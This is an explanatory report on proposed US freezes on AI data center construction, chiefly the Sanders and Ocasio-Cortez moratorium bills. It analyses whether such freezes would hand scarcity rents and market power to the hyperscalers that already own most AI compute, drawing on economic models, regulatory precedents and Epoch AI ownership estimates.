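# Data center construction freezes and the market power of companies that already own AI compute

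## What a construction freeze would stop and what it would leave running

A construction freeze is a legal halt to building new data centers for artificial intelligence that lets existing ones keep operating. Members of the US Congress introduced a national version in 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 116 municipalities with local moratoriums at the end of June that year, and New York and Texas have since held up some approvals statewide. Most of the debate is about electricity bills, water, noise and jobs, but a separate objection is about competition. If nobody may build new data centers, the existing ones become more valuable, and a few very large companies own most of them. Whether the objection holds depends on economics, who owns what, and the wording of the law.

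### From chip to user

AI models run on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The common unit for comparing these chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's peak speed as a number of H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. "AI compute" here means the total installed capacity of AI chips. Companies use it to train new models and to run finished ones for users.

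Technicians mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in cabinets called racks. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly what eight American homes use on average, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. A data center therefore needs a large grid connection and heavy cooling as well as floor space. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to restrict data centers, describes them as massive warehouses for servers, chips, storage and networking equipment. Chips can't run without power and cooling, so a limit on buildings can limit compute. The existing stock is the powered buildings and the chips in them on the day a freeze begins. The pipeline is the data centers that companies have planned or begun but not yet switched on.

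The largest data center owners, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. The company that owns the chips may not own the building, because many firms put their own servers in leased space. The industry's trade body, the Data Center Coalition, represents owners, operators and companies that lease large amounts of capacity.

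Cloud customers rent chips from these owners by the hour, at a rate called the GPU-hour price, or reserve thousands of them for years. Some of these customers are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A frontier developer may own its compute, as Google does, or rent much of it, as Anthropic does. Most smaller software companies pay for access to another company's model instead of owning or renting chips directly, and they build a product on that model to sell to end users. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, points out that before cloud computing a small software company had to buy servers and hire staff to run them before it could start. Renting removed that cost but left such firms exposed to changes in rental prices.

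### The text of S. 4214

The most concrete federal proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on March 25, 2026. Its official title mentions only the construction of new data centers, but under its operative sentence, no construction or upgrading of new or existing AI data centers may "commence or proceed" from the day of enactment until Congress passes further legislation.

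What the freeze would stop depends largely on what counts as an AI data center. The bill's definition covers all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, including server racks, on one site or on connected sites under common ownership or control. Such a site counts if it meets either of two tests. One test is whether anyone develops or operates AI models there "at scale". The bill does not define that phrase or set a minimum size for it, so a 5-megawatt hall full of GPUs might or might not fall under the ban.

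The other test is based on hardware. The site's rated capacity or peak load must exceed 20 megawatts, and the site must be designed or equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or to cool components with liquid. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one rack already reach 20 kilowatts, and 20 megawatts will run roughly 14,000 H100s after allowing for cooling. That is small by the standards of current projects; one proposed site in Chatham County, North Carolina, would draw 750 megawatts.

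The hardware test applies regardless of what the computers are used for. A 30-megawatt site that stores bank records and streams video is an AI data center under the bill if it can power one dense rack. A 60-megawatt site with air cooling and only low-power racks counts only if someone runs AI there at scale. The common-control rule stops a company from splitting one campus among subsidiaries to stay under 20 megawatts. It does not add up distant sites, so ten 19-megawatt buildings in ten counties would each fall outside the hardware test, though the use test could still cover them.

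Because S. 4214 uses the word "proceed" as well as "commence", a crew halfway through a building would have to stop. A law against new starts alone would grandfather projects already under construction, exempting them from the rule that binds newcomers. Local moratoriums tend to leave developers more room to argue for such an exemption. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to preserve their vested-rights claims, which assert that permits in hand and money already spent entitle them to finish. The Chatham County developer has sued on that ground, alleging that it spent more than $11 million in reliance on a zoning permit before the county imposed its moratorium.

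"Upgrading" has no definition either. The bill's definition of a data center includes racks and equipment, so replacing old chips with faster ones in an existing hall could count as an upgrade. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the ban as covering new data centers and the "expansion" of existing ones. That is narrower, because a company that replaces chips in the same building, on the same power supply, upgrades the data center without obviously expanding it.

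The bill would not stop anyone from operating an existing data center. It does not cap the electricity a site uses or the prices it charges, and it has no rule about whom the owner must serve. It orders the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, which implies that existing ones would keep running. The reports must cover eleven items, including water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and the financial vehicles behind each site. None of the items covers the number of chips, the price of renting them or the customers, so the reports would reveal little about whether owners were profiting from the freeze.

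The moratorium has no end date, and no agency could lift it. It ends only when Congress enacts one or more laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly terminate it. Those laws must provide for federal approval of AI products before release. They must ensure that workers share in the economic gains, which fits the complaint about a "handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They must also hold future data centers to conditions on utility bills, environmental harm, local consent, subsidies and union labor. A later Congress could ignore the list and repeal the moratorium, because no Congress can bind its successors, but it would still have to pass a statute. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends a "time-bound" moratorium and cites the Sanders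 proposal as a strong example, although the bill contains no time limit. A shortage known to end in twelve months is worth far less to an owner of existing data centers than one that lasts until Congress agrees on how to regulate AI.

A final provision would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers in any country without comparable laws. The ban would also cover re-exports and transfers within such a country. It is evidently meant to keep companies from moving construction overseas.

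### Where the bills stand

S. 4214 is still in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the companion bill, H.R. 9442, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on June 24, 2026. Its operative sections match those of the Senate bill. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists fifteen sponsors, all Democrats, and a referral to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees. The Office of Rep. Frank Pallone's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, declared support for a national moratorium the day H.R. 9442 was introduced.

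That support did not advance the bill. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) noted in late July that the proposal had gained relatively little traction, partly because members of both parties feared losing ground to China. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley analysts assumed no nationwide moratorium in their base case. The November elections improved the bill's prospects somewhat. Democrats won both chambers, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House members urged passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Both bills lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto whatever passed.

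### The entrenchment claim

The competition objection is a chain of six premises, each of which leans on the ones before it:

1. A freeze caps the supply of AI compute.
2. Demand for AI compute keeps growing.
3. The price of using AI compute therefore rises.
4. Companies that own the existing stock gain.
5. Companies that must rent lose.
6. AI development therefore concentrates in fewer companies.

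*The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026), an essay for the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, gives the fullest short statement of the argument that moratoriums help incumbents. Depp argues that moratoriums shield existing data centers from new competitors and make their computing capacity more valuable. They also favor big companies, which can afford to wait out a pause, fight it in court or build in another state. A policy sold as a restraint on large technology companies may therefore become "Big Tech's best moat". Depp does not estimate the size of these effects. The essay also argues that a blocked facility "simply goes elsewhere". If building moves to the next state, however, national supply keeps growing and the owners of existing data centers gain little. The moat argument therefore fits a national freeze with an export ban much better than the state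 measures that prompted the essay.

Some on the left also make this claim. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls the Sanders bill a strategic blunder because it is likely to worsen the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop. Other critics make only part of the argument. ACT argues that moratoriums would not pause demand for AI tools and would hurt smaller firms by making the infrastructure beneath those tools scarcer and more expensive. The Cato Institute also assumes growing demand and warns that new companies would find it harder to start, but it makes no argument about concentration. Koopman and Frazier write in *The problem with pausing data centers* that constraining computing "rations progress through politics".

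The Data Center Coalition opposes a moratorium, which its federal affairs director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) "risks rationing access to digital services". If the entrenchment claim were true, one would expect rationing, but one would also expect the coalition's members to welcome a freeze, since they own much of what would become scarce. They could oppose a freeze even if the claim is true, because they are also spending billions of dollars on expansion, and an owner can gain on the buildings it has while losing more on the ones it can no longer finish. Their opposition does suggest that whether owners gain needs checking company by company.

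Supporters of restrictions argue that the building boom itself concentrates power. Local Progress describes it as a push by Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and others to consolidate control over the economy. In this view, unrestricted construction widens the lead of the companies already ahead, because they pay for most of the new capacity.

### What theory can settle and what it cannot

When demand grows and supply is capped, prices rise until some buyers give up. Owners then collect a scarcity rent, which is income above what it takes to keep an asset in use, earned because supply cannot expand. Scarcity rent does not require a dominant company. In a city that stops issuing building permits, a thousand small landlords can all collect it. Market power, by contrast, is a seller's ability to raise prices profitably by withholding supply or worsening terms. A freeze could produce large rents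 without increasing anyone's market power, and people who talk about a "moat" tend to confuse the two.

Whether supply would stop growing depends on what "upgrading" turns out to mean, how much more work engineers can get out of installed chips, and how much is built abroad. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* reports that when Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, construction continued in the wider region, and predicts that an American freeze would have the same result. The export ban in S. 4214 is meant to keep supply from growing abroad, but Singapore's experience cannot show whether it would work.

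Commonly cited figures are a poor measure of demand for compute. ACT cites projections that data centers could use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030. Those projections cover every kind of data center and rest partly on construction plans that a freeze would stop. They are of little use for estimating what customers would pay for a fixed quantity of compute.

Who gains and who loses from a freeze depends on ownership and contracts. A cloud company that has leased its chips to one customer for five years at a fixed price cannot raise that price when compute becomes scarce. Until the lease ends, the customer gains by paying less than the market rate. A frontier developer with long reservations could fare better than a cloud company whose campus is half finished. The most exposed renters are those who buy by the hour or whose contracts are about to expire.

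Concentration is the least direct of the claimed effects of a freeze. A hyperscaler with scarce chips could keep them for its own models or rent them to the highest bidder, which might well be a rival developer with a better model and more revenue per chip. Price theory does not predict which it would choose. The claim also depends on a comparison with what would happen without a freeze, and supporters of a freeze argue that unrestricted building concentrates power. Both policies could concentrate AI development, in which case the dispute is over which would do so more.

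## How a cap on supply produces scarcity rents

How much a freeze would raise the price of compute depends on how fast demand grows, how much supply can still grow, and how readily buyers cut back as the price rises.

### The price effect

Economists measure buyers' sensitivity to price by the elasticity of demand, written e here. If e is 2, a 1 percent price rise cuts the amount buyers want by about 2 percent. Suppose e is the same at every price, so that buyers want A × p^(−e) chip-hours at a price of p, where A covers everything else that affects demand. Now let demand at any given price grow by a factor g while supply grows by a factor s. If p₀ is the old price, the new price p₁ has to bring the larger demand down to the available supply:

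g × A × p₁^(−e) = s × A × p₀^(−e)

Rearranging gives the price rise:

p₁ / p₀ = (g / s)^(1/e)

If demand triples (g = 3), the price rises by these multiples:

| Supply growth | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 1) | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 percent (s = 1.3) | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The elasticity of demand matters more here than the modest growth in supply, and it changes over time. A developer halfway through a training run can't easily cut back, so elasticity is low at first. Given a year, the same developer can move to smaller models or drop its least profitable products, so elasticity rises. A freeze could therefore cause a sharp price rise that partly fades even if supply never grows.

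The formula assumes that buyers are already using every available chip. If some chips sit idle when a freeze begins, buyers use those first as demand grows, and the price rises later. Supply here means computing work, so software that gets 30 percent more work out of the same chips counts as s = 1.3.

The table compares prices after a freeze with prices before it, which overstates the freeze's effect because supply might lag demand even without one. A fairer comparison is between prices at the same date with and without a freeze. If demand is the same in both cases, demand growth cancels out, and the price with a freeze divided by the price without one is (s without a freeze / s with a freeze)^(1/e). If supply would have grown to 2.5 times its starting level but instead grows to 1.3 times, the freeze raises the price by 92 percent when e is 1 and by 39 percent when e is 2. Demand growth still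 matters indirectly, because it determines how much companies would have built without a freeze.

Higher prices on existing chips transfer money from renters to owners. One million chips in use 80 percent of the time supply about 7 billion chip-hours a year (1,000,000 × 8,760 × 0.8), so each $1 rise in the hourly price transfers about $7 billion a year. If the price starts at $2, a figure chosen for round numbers, it rises by about $1 when e = 2 and s = 1.3. When e = 1 and supply does not grow, it rises to $6, and the transfer is about $28 billion a year. The cap also causes a loss that benefits no one, because companies never install some chips that buyers would have paid to use.

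An owner that uses its own chips benefits even though no one pays it for them, because it pays only the cost of running them while a competitor that rents pays the market price.

### Scarcity without a dominant seller

A cap on supply can produce scarcity rents even when there are many owners. Two old, conflicting models of markets with two sellers help show what having only a few owners adds. In the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand's model, the sellers compete on price and can produce as much as they like, so each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's earlier model, the sellers choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, which stays above cost.

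*Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) combines Cournot's model of competition over quantity with Bertrand's model of competition over price. Two identical firms first decide how much capacity to build, then learn what the other has built and set their prices. The compute market resembles this sequence, because owners install chips and then compete to rent them out. Kreps and Scheinkman proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium is Cournot's. Price competition does not push the price down to cost, because neither firm has built enough to serve the whole market.

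Suppose the hourly price in dollars is 12 − q, where q is the number of chips for rent in millions. Owning and housing a chip costs $3 an hour, and running it costs nothing extra. Two owners will each build 3 million chips and charge $6 an hour. Neither gains by charging less, since it is already renting out every chip. An owner that charged $7 would rent out only 2 million chips and earn $14 million an hour instead of $18 million.

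If demand grows so that the price is 18 − q while construction is frozen, the 6 million chips rent for $12. Again neither owner gains by charging more, because at $13 it would rent out only 2 million chips and its income would fall from $36 million an hour to $26 million. The price would still be $12 if two hundred firms owned the same 6 million chips, so all of the increase is scarcity rent.

Without the freeze, the price would have depended heavily on the number of owners. Two owners would have expanded to 5 million chips each, and the price would have been $8 an hour. Two hundred would have kept building until the price was close to $3. In this example, the freeze costs renters $4 an hour in the concentrated market and about $9 in the competitive one. Some supporters of a freeze say that a few companies already control the supply of compute, which implies that the actual market is closer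 to the concentrated case. If they are right, a freeze does less additional harm to renters than its critics suppose, though it still does some.

An owner with market power could also raise the price by holding back some of its existing chips, but in the model this is profitable only when capacity is large relative to demand. With 5 million chips each and the original demand, the price that fills every chip would be $2. An owner that charged $3.50 would leave 1.5 million chips idle but earn $12.25 million an hour instead of $10 million. Growing demand under a freeze makes withholding less profitable, since the price at which every chip rents keeps rising.

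With the constant-elasticity demand used earlier, and ignoring running costs, an owner gains by idling chips only if its share of the market is greater than e. If e is 1 or more, no owner gains. If e is 0.3, an owner with 40 percent of the market does. Withholding is therefore mainly a risk in the first months of a shortage, when buyers have few ways to adjust, or when several owners act together.

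A model with one round of pricing leaves out coordination. Kreps and Scheinkman say they are not trying to portray a real duopoly, and they expect dealings over many periods to change the outcome greatly. Under a freeze, the same owners would set prices month after month, knowing that no newcomer could build and undercut them. In *Profiting from Regulation*, a study of Europe's carbon market, Bushnell, Chong and Mansur (2009) note that environmental rules can act as a barrier to entry or even as a "collusive focal point", a signal that lets firms settle on a price without talking. A freeze might therefore increase market power over time, as well as scarcity rent.

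### When a freeze pays an owner

An owner that is also building has something to lose. Let K be the number of existing chips whose price it is free to raise, and Δp the increase in the hourly price that the freeze causes. Let N be the number of chips it planned to add, and m the hourly profit it expected on each after paying for the chip, the building and the power. If it would have kept all these chips equally busy, the freeze pays only if

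K × Δp > N × m

Suppose a company owns 1 million chips and plans to add 500,000 more, each with an expected profit of 50 cents per hour of use. A construction freeze then blocks the planned chips and raises the price of compute by $1 per chip-hour. At 80 percent use, the company earns an extra $7.0 billion a year on its existing chips and loses $1.75 billion in expected profit on the planned ones, a net gain of more than $5 billion a year.

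A second owner has 200,000 chips and had planned to add 1 million. It has promised 150,000 of its chips to customers at a fixed price, so it can raise the price on only 50,000. Under a freeze, it gains $350 million on those 50,000 chips and gives up $3.5 billion from the chips it cannot add. If none of its existing chips were under contract, it would still gain only $1.4 billion. It may also owe interest on loans for half-finished buildings, whether or not they open.

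The ratio of planned chips to existing ones separates the two. With these figures, a freeze is profitable for any owner that planned fewer than two new chips for each chip it could reprice. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, a survey of rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones, similarly concludes that barriers to entry in general most benefit firms with no plans to expand, because the barriers also stop their competitors from growing.

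The expected profit m is hard to observe, and whether a freeze benefits an owner depends heavily on it. In a perfectly competitive industry, new capacity earns just enough to cover its costs, including a normal return to investors, so m is zero and a freeze benefits every owner that has any chips to reprice. Companies that expect new data centers to earn far more have much more to lose from a freeze. The Data Center Coalition's opposition to a moratorium is more consistent with its members expecting these higher profits, though they might instead doubt that prices would rise as far as the theory implies.

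If a freeze is temporary, a company that already owns data centers collects the higher price only while the shortage lasts. It also loses profit on its planned projects only because they are delayed, unless customers or financing disappear in the meantime. Having many planned projects is less of a handicap if the company can resume building the day the freeze ends.

### Who collects the rent

The "owner" of AI compute is often several companies. Suppose a landlord leases a powered hall to a cloud company for ten years. The cloud company fills it with chips and rents them to an AI developer under a four-year contract at $2 an hour. The developer has three years left on its contract when a freeze begins and the market price rises to $4.

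For those three years the developer collects the scarcity rent, because it pays $2 for compute worth $4. If its contract allows subletting, it can take the difference in cash, and if not, it still has cheaper compute than a competitor that signs up now. When the reservation ends, the cloud company can charge $4 and collect the gain itself. When the building lease ends some years later, the landlord can raise the rent on the hall, and the cloud company can't threaten to move to a new building because there are none.

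How much of the scarcity rent the landlord can take at that point depends on whether the law allows new chips in old buildings. If it does, the landlord can take most of the rent, because another tenant could bring its own chips. Factories can still make chips, so only the powered hall is in short supply. If replacement is illegal, as it might be under S. 4214, which bans "upgrading" without defining it, the landlord needs the chips already in the hall as much as their owner needs the hall. The two would have to bargain over the gain, and there is no firm theoretical answer about how they would split it. A company that owns both the building and the chips does not have to bargain with a landlord.

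Electricity suppliers are less able to capture the scarcity rents. Where a state commission sets a utility's rates according to its costs, the utility can't charge more just because compute is scarce. An independent power producer can ask for a higher price when its contract with a data center expires. But the freeze has removed the new data centers that would otherwise have bid for its power, so the producer probably earns less than it would have without the freeze.

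Under a construction freeze, chip makers lose sales for new data centers, but they can recover part of that loss if owners are allowed to replace old chips. A chip that does twice the work of an old one on the same power earns about twice as much in a data center whose power supply can't grow. A manufacturer with few rivals can charge for much of that difference, so some of the scarcity rent would go to the chip maker rather than the data center's owner.

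Contracts also slow the rise in what renters pay. If a cloud company's customers are on four-year contracts at $2 that expire at an even rate, and the market price jumps to $4 and stays there, the average customer pays $2.50 after one year and $3 after two. Owners' incomes rise at the same pace. After a one-year freeze, three-quarters of those contracts would still be at $2, so customers rather than owners would get most of the gain from the higher market price.

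### What earlier caps did

Economists worked out most of this theory for pollution control. In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to explain why governments so often impose direct limits on pollution instead of the taxes most economists favored. Yohe's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* recounts their argument that the regulated firms prefer limits and have the political means to get them.

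Stavins describes a competitive industry of identical firms, each just covering its costs, that can meet a pollution limit only by producing less. Total output falls and the price rises. If the limit is not too severe, the new price exceeds every firm's average cost. For example, if the old price was $10, e is 0.5 and each firm has to cut output by a tenth, the price formula gives a new price of about $12.35. Every firm then makes a profit as long as its average cost stays below that price. The profit attracts new firms, so it lasts only if something keeps them out. Stavins says outright bans on entry are rare because it is politically easier to make entry expensive, but a construction freeze is such a ban. It is also better for existing firms than the pollution limit, since they don't have to cut output.

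*A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) extended the argument to firms that can change their methods as well as their output. It also tested the argument on a federal standard that limited textile workers' exposure to cotton dust. The standard took effect in 1980, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. According to *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995), the test used twelve months of monthly stock returns for fourteen textile firms. The firms' stocks did better than the general market's returns would have predicted, which suggests that investors expected the rule to raise profits.

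That result did not hold up well. In *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, Hughes, Magat and Ricks used daily returns around seventeen events in the rule's history. Feroz and colleagues report that the study found cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, but its abstract makes a weaker claim. No single event moved share prices significantly, and the events together suggest that investors expected the industry to suffer or to be unaffected. Larger cotton firms showed no advantage.

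Feroz and colleagues used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 instead of share prices. They found that surviving firms, especially large ones, became more efficient after 1981, while the number of firms kept falling. But that number was already falling before the standard, and imports were rising, so the standard may have had little to do with the decline.

The cotton case is weak support for the theory and is also a poor test of a construction freeze. The dust standard made existing mills spend money, but a freeze imposes no such cost on a data center that is already running, so textile firms' losses are not evidence that data center owners would lose. The Cato Institute's *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* reports that environmental regulation reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems. That finding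 is limited in the same way, because those plants had to pay for pollution control, which may have burdened small plants more.

Evidence from Europe's carbon market is stronger. The European Union capped emissions in 2005 and gave companies most of the permits they needed for free. In late April 2006 the first emissions reports leaked, traders realized that permits were less scarce than they had thought, and the permit price collapsed. Bushnell and colleagues examined the share prices of 90 companies in carbon-intensive industries and about 600 companies in a broad index.

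When permits became cheap, shares fell most in industries that used a lot of carbon or electricity. If the cap had only been a cost, shares in polluting industries should have risen. Investors evidently believed that expensive permits had raised product prices by more than they had raised costs. In industries with more permits than they needed, companies with the largest free allocations lost the most. Owners of data centers would lose in much the same way if a freeze ended unexpectedly.

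Weaker evidence suggested that the gains were concentrated in industries with little international trade, where foreign producers could not undercut the higher price. For compute, this would depend on how easily American customers could use data centers abroad, which S. 4214's export ban is meant to limit. Carbon permits were also easier on newcomers than a construction freeze would be, because a company building a new factory could buy permits from someone else. Under a freeze, no one can buy permission to build, so a newcomer has to rent or buy existing data centers.

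Import quotas cap supply, as a construction freeze does. *Foreign Profits and the Political Economy of Quotas* cites an estimate that quotas then in force transferred more than $9 billion to the holders of import rights. The economist George Stigler asked why the American oil industry had obtained import quotas, officially for national defense, when a tariff would have served that purpose at lower cost. A tariff would have sent the profits to the treasury.

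Rules that are stricter for new plants than for old ones are the closest parallel to a freeze that exempts existing data centers. Stavins's survey found consistent evidence that such rules keep old equipment in service. The best-studied example is the Clean Air Act's New Source Review program, which requires new power plants to install modern pollution controls and largely exempts existing ones. One study in the survey, covering 1969 to 1983, found that environmental regulation had raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent. Another, of several manufacturing industries between 1963 and 1992, found that the program reduced the number of new plants and kept otherwise unprofitable old ones in business.

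A firm keeps a machine until maintaining it costs as much as it brings in. A rule that bans new machines or makes them more expensive raises the income from old ones, so firms keep them longer.

The program also left unclear what counted as a modification. An existing plant lost its exemption if a major change increased its emissions, but routine maintenance was allowed. In 1999 the government began enforcement cases accusing utilities of passing off major upgrades as maintenance. Stavins argues that the uncertainty discouraged owners from maintaining or improving their plants. S. 4214's ban on "upgrading" could similarly discourage owners from replacing failed servers with newer models, because doing so might break the law.

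The comparison between power plants and data centers fails mainly because chips don't last as long as power plants. A coal plant can run for decades, and Stavins expects such rules to have the greatest effect where equipment is long-lived. Data center buildings and grid connections are long-lived too. A freeze that allows owners to replace chips may even shorten the chips' working lives. An owner has a reason to scrap an old chip that still covers its running costs, because a newer chip could earn more from the same power. If a freeze bans replacement, owners will run old chips for as long as they work, as the utilities did with their old plants.

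New York's taxi medallions show how large a scarcity rent can grow. A medallion is the right to operate a cab, and owners could sell it separately from the car. The city froze the number of taxis in 1937, and from the 1940s to the mid-1990s there were just under 12,000. By 2014 a single medallion sold for more than $1 million, many times the price of a car. Nearly all of that price reflected the right to work in a market that others could not enter.

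Most of the gain went to whoever held a medallion as its price rose. Someone who bought one at the peak paid for the future rent in the purchase price and earned no extra profit from it. If a freeze raised the value of data centers, the companies that owned them when it began would gain in the same way, while later buyers would pay the higher price. Medallion owners lost most of their gain when Uber and other app-based services began carrying passengers outside the cap, and by 2018 some medallions sold for less than $200,000.

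A taxi medallion never wears out, so its price included rent that buyers expected to collect indefinitely. An extra $1 an hour in rental price earns a chip's owner about $7,000 a year if the chip is in use 80 percent of the time. At a 10 percent discount rate, that income would be worth about $70,000 today if it lasted forever, but only about $27,000 if the chip is obsolete after five years. The powered space that houses the chip is more like a medallion, if the law lets its owner install new chips there.

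## Who owns the existing stock, and which companies would gain or lose

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and two of the leading frontier developers own almost none.

### Ownership at the end of 2025

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when the world total was about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly a quarter, mostly in tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs itself. The hyperscaler figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

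| Owner | Millions of H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1.0 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1.0 | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 | 17% |

Few companies publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each one spends. Epoch AI checks the result against the companies' capital spending. It also adds 3 to 6 percent to the hyperscalers' chip counts because they pay less per chip than other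 buyers. It assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip, Amazon's equivalent, to Amazon.

Epoch AI could test its method on CoreWeave because the company publishes its power capacity. It calculated that CoreWeave's chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and the company's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The hyperscaler figures are less certain. Google's TPUs, for example, could amount to between 3.1 million and 4.5 million H100e. The estimates also leave out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, although Epoch AI says both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

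Epoch AI first estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again among the unnamed owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e and lowered every named company's share. Epoch AI corrected the error on April 15, 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a lower world total of just over 15 million H100e, probably because it covers sales only through the third quarter of 2025.

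These figures only approximate the stock that a freeze would leave running. They count chips from when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The figures also cover the whole world, while S. 4214 would freeze construction only in the United States, and they are already out of date. If AI compute keeps doubling or tripling each year, chips added during 2026 will make up at least half of the year-end stock.

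A company that owns chips may not own the building and power supply they depend on, which may be scarcer than the chips under a freeze. Oracle bought the chips at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, but the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. According to Network World, Synergy Research Group found that 60 percent of hyperscale data center capacity is in buildings that the operators built and own. Landlords and investors hold much of the rest and could capture some of the extra profit that a shortage creates.

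### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI compute five frontier developers used in December 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined.

| Developer | Median, millions of H100e | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
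| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million that were probably operating. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The estimate for Anthropic is less certain than the one for OpenAI because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity.

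Google owns nearly three times as much AI compute as OpenAI uses, but DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which sells capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic. DeepMind shares the other half with internal work such as ranking ads. A frontier developer inside a hyperscaler therefore must compete for chips with the parent company's paying customers and its older businesses.

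SpaceX's AI division shows that an owner may rent scarce chips even to a direct competitor. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. But it was planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100e, so it expected to replace the capacity it rented out. Under a freeze it could not count on replacing that capacity, so it might keep more of its chips.

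### How concentrated ownership is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. Google's 25 percent share contributes 625 points, while Oracle's share of just over 5 percent contributes about 28. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

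The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together contribute about 1,260 points to the index. The remaining owners hold about 22 percent of AI compute. They would add almost nothing if thousands of tiny companies shared that 22 percent, and about 90 points if five companies the size of CoreWeave held nearly all of it. CoreWeave is probably the largest owner after the hyperscalers, so the index should lie between 1,260 and 1,350, about the same as for a market of seven or eight equal companies. Using either end of the range for Google's TPU count changes the index by less than 100 points.

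A renter can't choose among all these owners, because Meta uses nearly all its chips itself and Google uses about half. The concentration index is roughly 1,400 to 1,550 without those chips, xAI and the Chinese companies, assuming that all the remaining chips are for rent. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar figure of 1,410 for cloud platforms. Both figures are below 1,800, but a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place has fewer sellers to choose from than the index implies. Akimitsu also warns that a concentration index does not by itself measure market power, because companies can gain share by being more efficient.

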